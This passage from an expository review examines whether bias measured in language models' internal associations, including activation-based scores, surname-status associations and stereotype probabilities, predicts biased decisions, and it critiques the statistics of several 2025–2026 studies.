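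With six concepts, a correlation has to reach about 0.89 in either direction to be significant at the 5% level, so a single result of 0.94 is fairly unlikely to be chance. But Gao and colleagues calculated twelve such correlations. Five of them reach that level, and one of those is −0.94. A correlation of 0.71 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.2 to 0.97. The ranks can also depend on tiny differences. In Gemma-2-2B, the F1 gaps for price and music were 1.55 and 1.67 percentage points, so a few reviews could have swapped their ranks.

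The last two columns do concern a social group, because they compare gender bias across up to 40 occupations. But SEAT also compares internal vectors, so agreement with it is weak evidence about behavior. The perplexity test measures the probability a model assigns to a piece of text after a male or a female version of a prompt. It is the only output measure of gender bias compared with BiasLens, and the correlations are just 0.15 to 0.49.

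Gao and colleagues also say that a patient's insurance status can lead a model to biased diagnoses, but their evidence is a set of BiasLens scores, such as 0.11 for surgery with public and private insurance, rather than a comparison of diagnoses. In the same results for Gemma-2-2B, the lowest score was 0.0008, for pain with White and Black. Yet Ahsan and Wallace found that the chat version of this model favored Black patients in decisions about pain medication. The models and tasks differ somewhat, but an auditor would be wrong to take a score near zero as a sign that decisions are fair.

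### Different versions of one model

*Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States* (Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) provides newer and more extensive evidence from language models' activations. The study compared versions of the same model, which avoids many of the differences between separate models. The researchers fine-tuned one copy of each Mistral, Llama and Gemma model on harmless data and another on harmful data, then blended the two copies in five proportions. Together with the two unblended copies, this gave seven versions of each model, from safe to harmful.

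Fine-tuning changes the space of activations, so the researchers represented each sentence by its cosine similarities to 1,000 neutral "anchor" sentences. They then measured whether sentences about a group were closer to positive sentences ("This person is trustworthy") or to negative ones. Suppose a group's sentences are 0.3 from the positive sentences and 0.4 from the negative ones in the original model. The score is 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1. If the distances are 0.4 and 0.3 after fine-tuning, the score falls to −0.1. This shift of −0.2 means the group has moved toward the negative sentences.

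The shift correlated significantly with the change in biased output in 15 of 18 combinations of model, benchmark and fine-tuning method. The strongest correlation had a magnitude of 0.84. The correlations were weakest for Gemma, the smallest model, and one was nearly zero (−0.04). The pattern also held in 21 versions that were trained separately instead of blended.

This is useful evidence that the shift can help predict a change in behavior, but weaker evidence that the shift causes it, because training on harmful data changes many things at once. Training could move every group closer to negative sentences and also make the model write more harmful answers, without the first change affecting the second. A stricter test would check whether, within a single version of the model, the groups with the largest shifts also receive the worst treatment. Jeliński and colleagues don't claim that the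 geometry of activations determines behavior, and they recommend the method as a complement to output tests.

### Chilean surnames

*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested whether models that associate a Chilean surname with high status also favor people with that surname. The study used ten surnames typical of the Chilean elite, ten common ones and ten rare ones. The rare surnames helped separate the effect of status from the effect of rarity. Eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.6 Flash, each answered 1,032 prompts.

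To measure the association, X had the models divide 100 points among possible backgrounds, such as universities of different prestige. Depending on the model, elite surnames received 6 to 62 more points for high-status backgrounds than common surnames did, and the difference was significant in seven of the eight models. When the models could decline to guess, four always declined. Gemini guessed for every elite surname but no others.

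The models then scored 192 invented applicants for university places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid. Each applicant appeared once with an elite surname and once with a common one, and nothing else changed. The average difference ranged from −1.4 to +0.5 points. Gemini had the strongest association, at 62 points, but its scores differed by only 0.01.

The association and the decision effect correlated at 0.20 across the eight models and at 0.07 across 80 combinations of model and surname pair. The first correlation is very weak evidence, because with only eight models the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.8. It also depends on the units, because the spread of scores differed greatly between models. X correlated the raw differences, but the standardized differences it also reports give −0.19. The second correlation makes a strong link less likely, but the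 decision scores varied so little with the surname that there was hardly anything for the association to predict. The small size of the decision effects is more informative than either correlation.

### Testing for the absence of an effect

An ordinary significance test can't establish that an effect is close to zero, because a small or noisy study can miss a large one. X therefore used an equivalence test. The researcher sets a margin in advance, here 0.10 standard deviations of a model's scores, and checks whether the data rule out larger effects in either direction. They do if the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

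For Qwen 3.7 Max, the difference of 0.536 points equals 0.031 standard deviations, so one standard deviation is about 17.3 points and the margin is about 1.73 points either way. The 90% interval runs from roughly −0.65 to 1.72, so Qwen just passes. GPT-5.4 Nano's scores were more spread out, which gives it a wider margin of about 3.7 points, but it fails because its interval, from about −6.0 to 3.5, extends beyond that margin. The data are too imprecise to exclude a larger difference, but they don't show that the model favors either group.

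Five models passed. Of the other three, Llama 4 Maverick came closest to showing a real bias, with a small advantage of 0.095 standard deviations for elite names (p = 0.04).

Choosing the margin means judging which effects matter. Suppose scores are normally distributed and a university admits the top 10% of applicants. An advantage of 0.10 standard deviations would raise a group's admission rate from 10% to about 12%, which some people would not consider negligible. Most of the measured differences were much smaller than 0.10 standard deviations.

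The study's main limitation for this question, as X acknowledges, is that it measures associations through prompted answers. It compares the associations in models' answers with those that affect their decisions, but doesn't measure the associations encoded inside the models. The results are good evidence against treating forced answers as a sign of discrimination, but they don't show that a measure based on activations would predict discrimination equally badly.

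The decisions were also narrow. X planned to repeat some runs and add an English-language version, but canceled both because spending had reached $7.10, above a preset limit of $6.75.

### Evidence for a link

The strongest correlations come from models that place images and text in a shared vector space. In *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models*, Ghate, Charlesworth and colleagues (2025) gave three of these models photographs of people from six groups, such as Black women and White men. They scored each image by whether it lay closer to positive or negative words. They also had each model retrieve the 500 best-matching sentences from about 20,000 and averaged how positive those sentences were. Across 114 analyses like this one, the average rank correlation between association and retrieval was 0.83.

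Much of this agreement probably arises because retrieval uses the same vectors as the association score. An image that lies closer to "happy" than to "sad" will tend to retrieve happier sentences. Ghate and colleagues argue that the link is not automatic, because its strength varied between groups. The result matters for image search, but a chatbot assessing a loan application doesn't simply choose the answer with the nearest vector.

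Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025) also studied such models in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*. They found correlations of 0.3 to 0.8 between many association scores and how well a model classifies and retrieves images. These results aren't further support, because they don't measure how the model treats different groups.

*Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025) found that gender bias in language models persists when the format of a question changes. It used WinoBias sentences to measure how much more often a model chose an occupation when the pronoun was male than when it was female. In one condition the model continued the text, and in others it answered multiple-choice questions. Across 40 occupations, the biases in the two formats correlated at 0.94 or more in all four models tested.

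Both measures are based on model outputs for the same sentences, although Sivakumar and colleagues call the first one intrinsic. The correlation is therefore strong evidence of consistent behavior but only indirect evidence about activations. It also doesn't measure the size of the bias. If the change of format cut the bias for every occupation by 80%, the correlation would still be 1.

In *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025) changed an association and then looked for a change in decisions, which is more informative than a correlation. They asked models questions such as who often struggles to repay loans, with "women" and "men" as the options. Llama-3.1-8B gave the stereotyped answers an average probability of 0.78 and the alternatives 0.22, a gap of 0.56. Training the model to balance the two reduced the gap to 0.06.

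They then trained three models, with and without this treatment, to predict people's income, employment and credit risk. The treatment reduced gender disparities in 23 of 27 comparisons, but often only slightly. In Llama's income predictions, a measure of how much error rates differ between men and women fell by about 7%, from 0.300 to 0.280, whereas the association had fallen by 89%. In its credit predictions, the same measure rose from 0.130 to 0.240.

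The effect may be small partly because much of the disparity comes from the data. A simple classifier with no language model had an even larger disparity on the income task (0.365), so removing a language model's stereotypes could have only a limited effect. Arzaghi and colleagues also measured the association through answer probabilities and retrained the whole model, so something other than the weaker stereotype may have caused the improvement. Giving other models the same amount of training on neutral questions would help test this.

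### Matching tasks, missing facts and tuning

The studies differ in how closely the association matches the task, so their results conflict less than they seem to. The relationship between association and behavior was strong when both measures used the same job words, the same sentences or the same vector space, but weak when a score for math and art was used to predict errors about jobs. An auditor who wants to predict hiring decisions should therefore measure how strongly a model associates a group with competence or reliability, since these associations are more likely to affect the decision than a general association with pleasantness.

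The amount of other evidence in the prompt also matters. When Llama 3 8B answered multiple-choice questions about WinoBias sentences, its average gender bias was 48.7 percentage points if the sentence left it unclear whom the pronoun referred to, and 7.3 if grammar settled it. The model's associations were the same in both cases, but they had much more influence when the text didn't supply the answer. X's applicants came with four kinds of relevant evidence, which may be why their surnames made so little difference. However, removing the explicit scoring weights from the prompt didn't produce a clear advantage for elite surnames either.

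A third possibility is that tuning trains models not to use associations they still encode, which would fit the mortgage study's equal approval rates. The WinoBias results support this explanation less well. Sivakumar and colleagues used the text-continuation measure to compare base and instruction-tuned versions of two models. With tuning, average bias fell from 40.9 to 34.1 points in Mistral 7B and from 30.9 to 29.5 in Falcon 40B, and the pattern across occupations hardly changed. Tuning may suppress bias more effectively in decisions that developers expect people to audit, such as lending, than in questions about pronouns.

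A prompt can also change a model's behavior without further training. When Sivakumar and colleagues began the prompt with reversed stereotypes, such as the claim that all flutists are men, the correlation between Llama 3 8B's original and prompted biases fell from 0.98 to −0.62. In Falcon 40B it stayed at 0.87. An association score calculated from separate, neutral sentences would be the same with or without the added claim, so it could not have been used to predict that Llama's biases would largely reverse and Falcon's would not.
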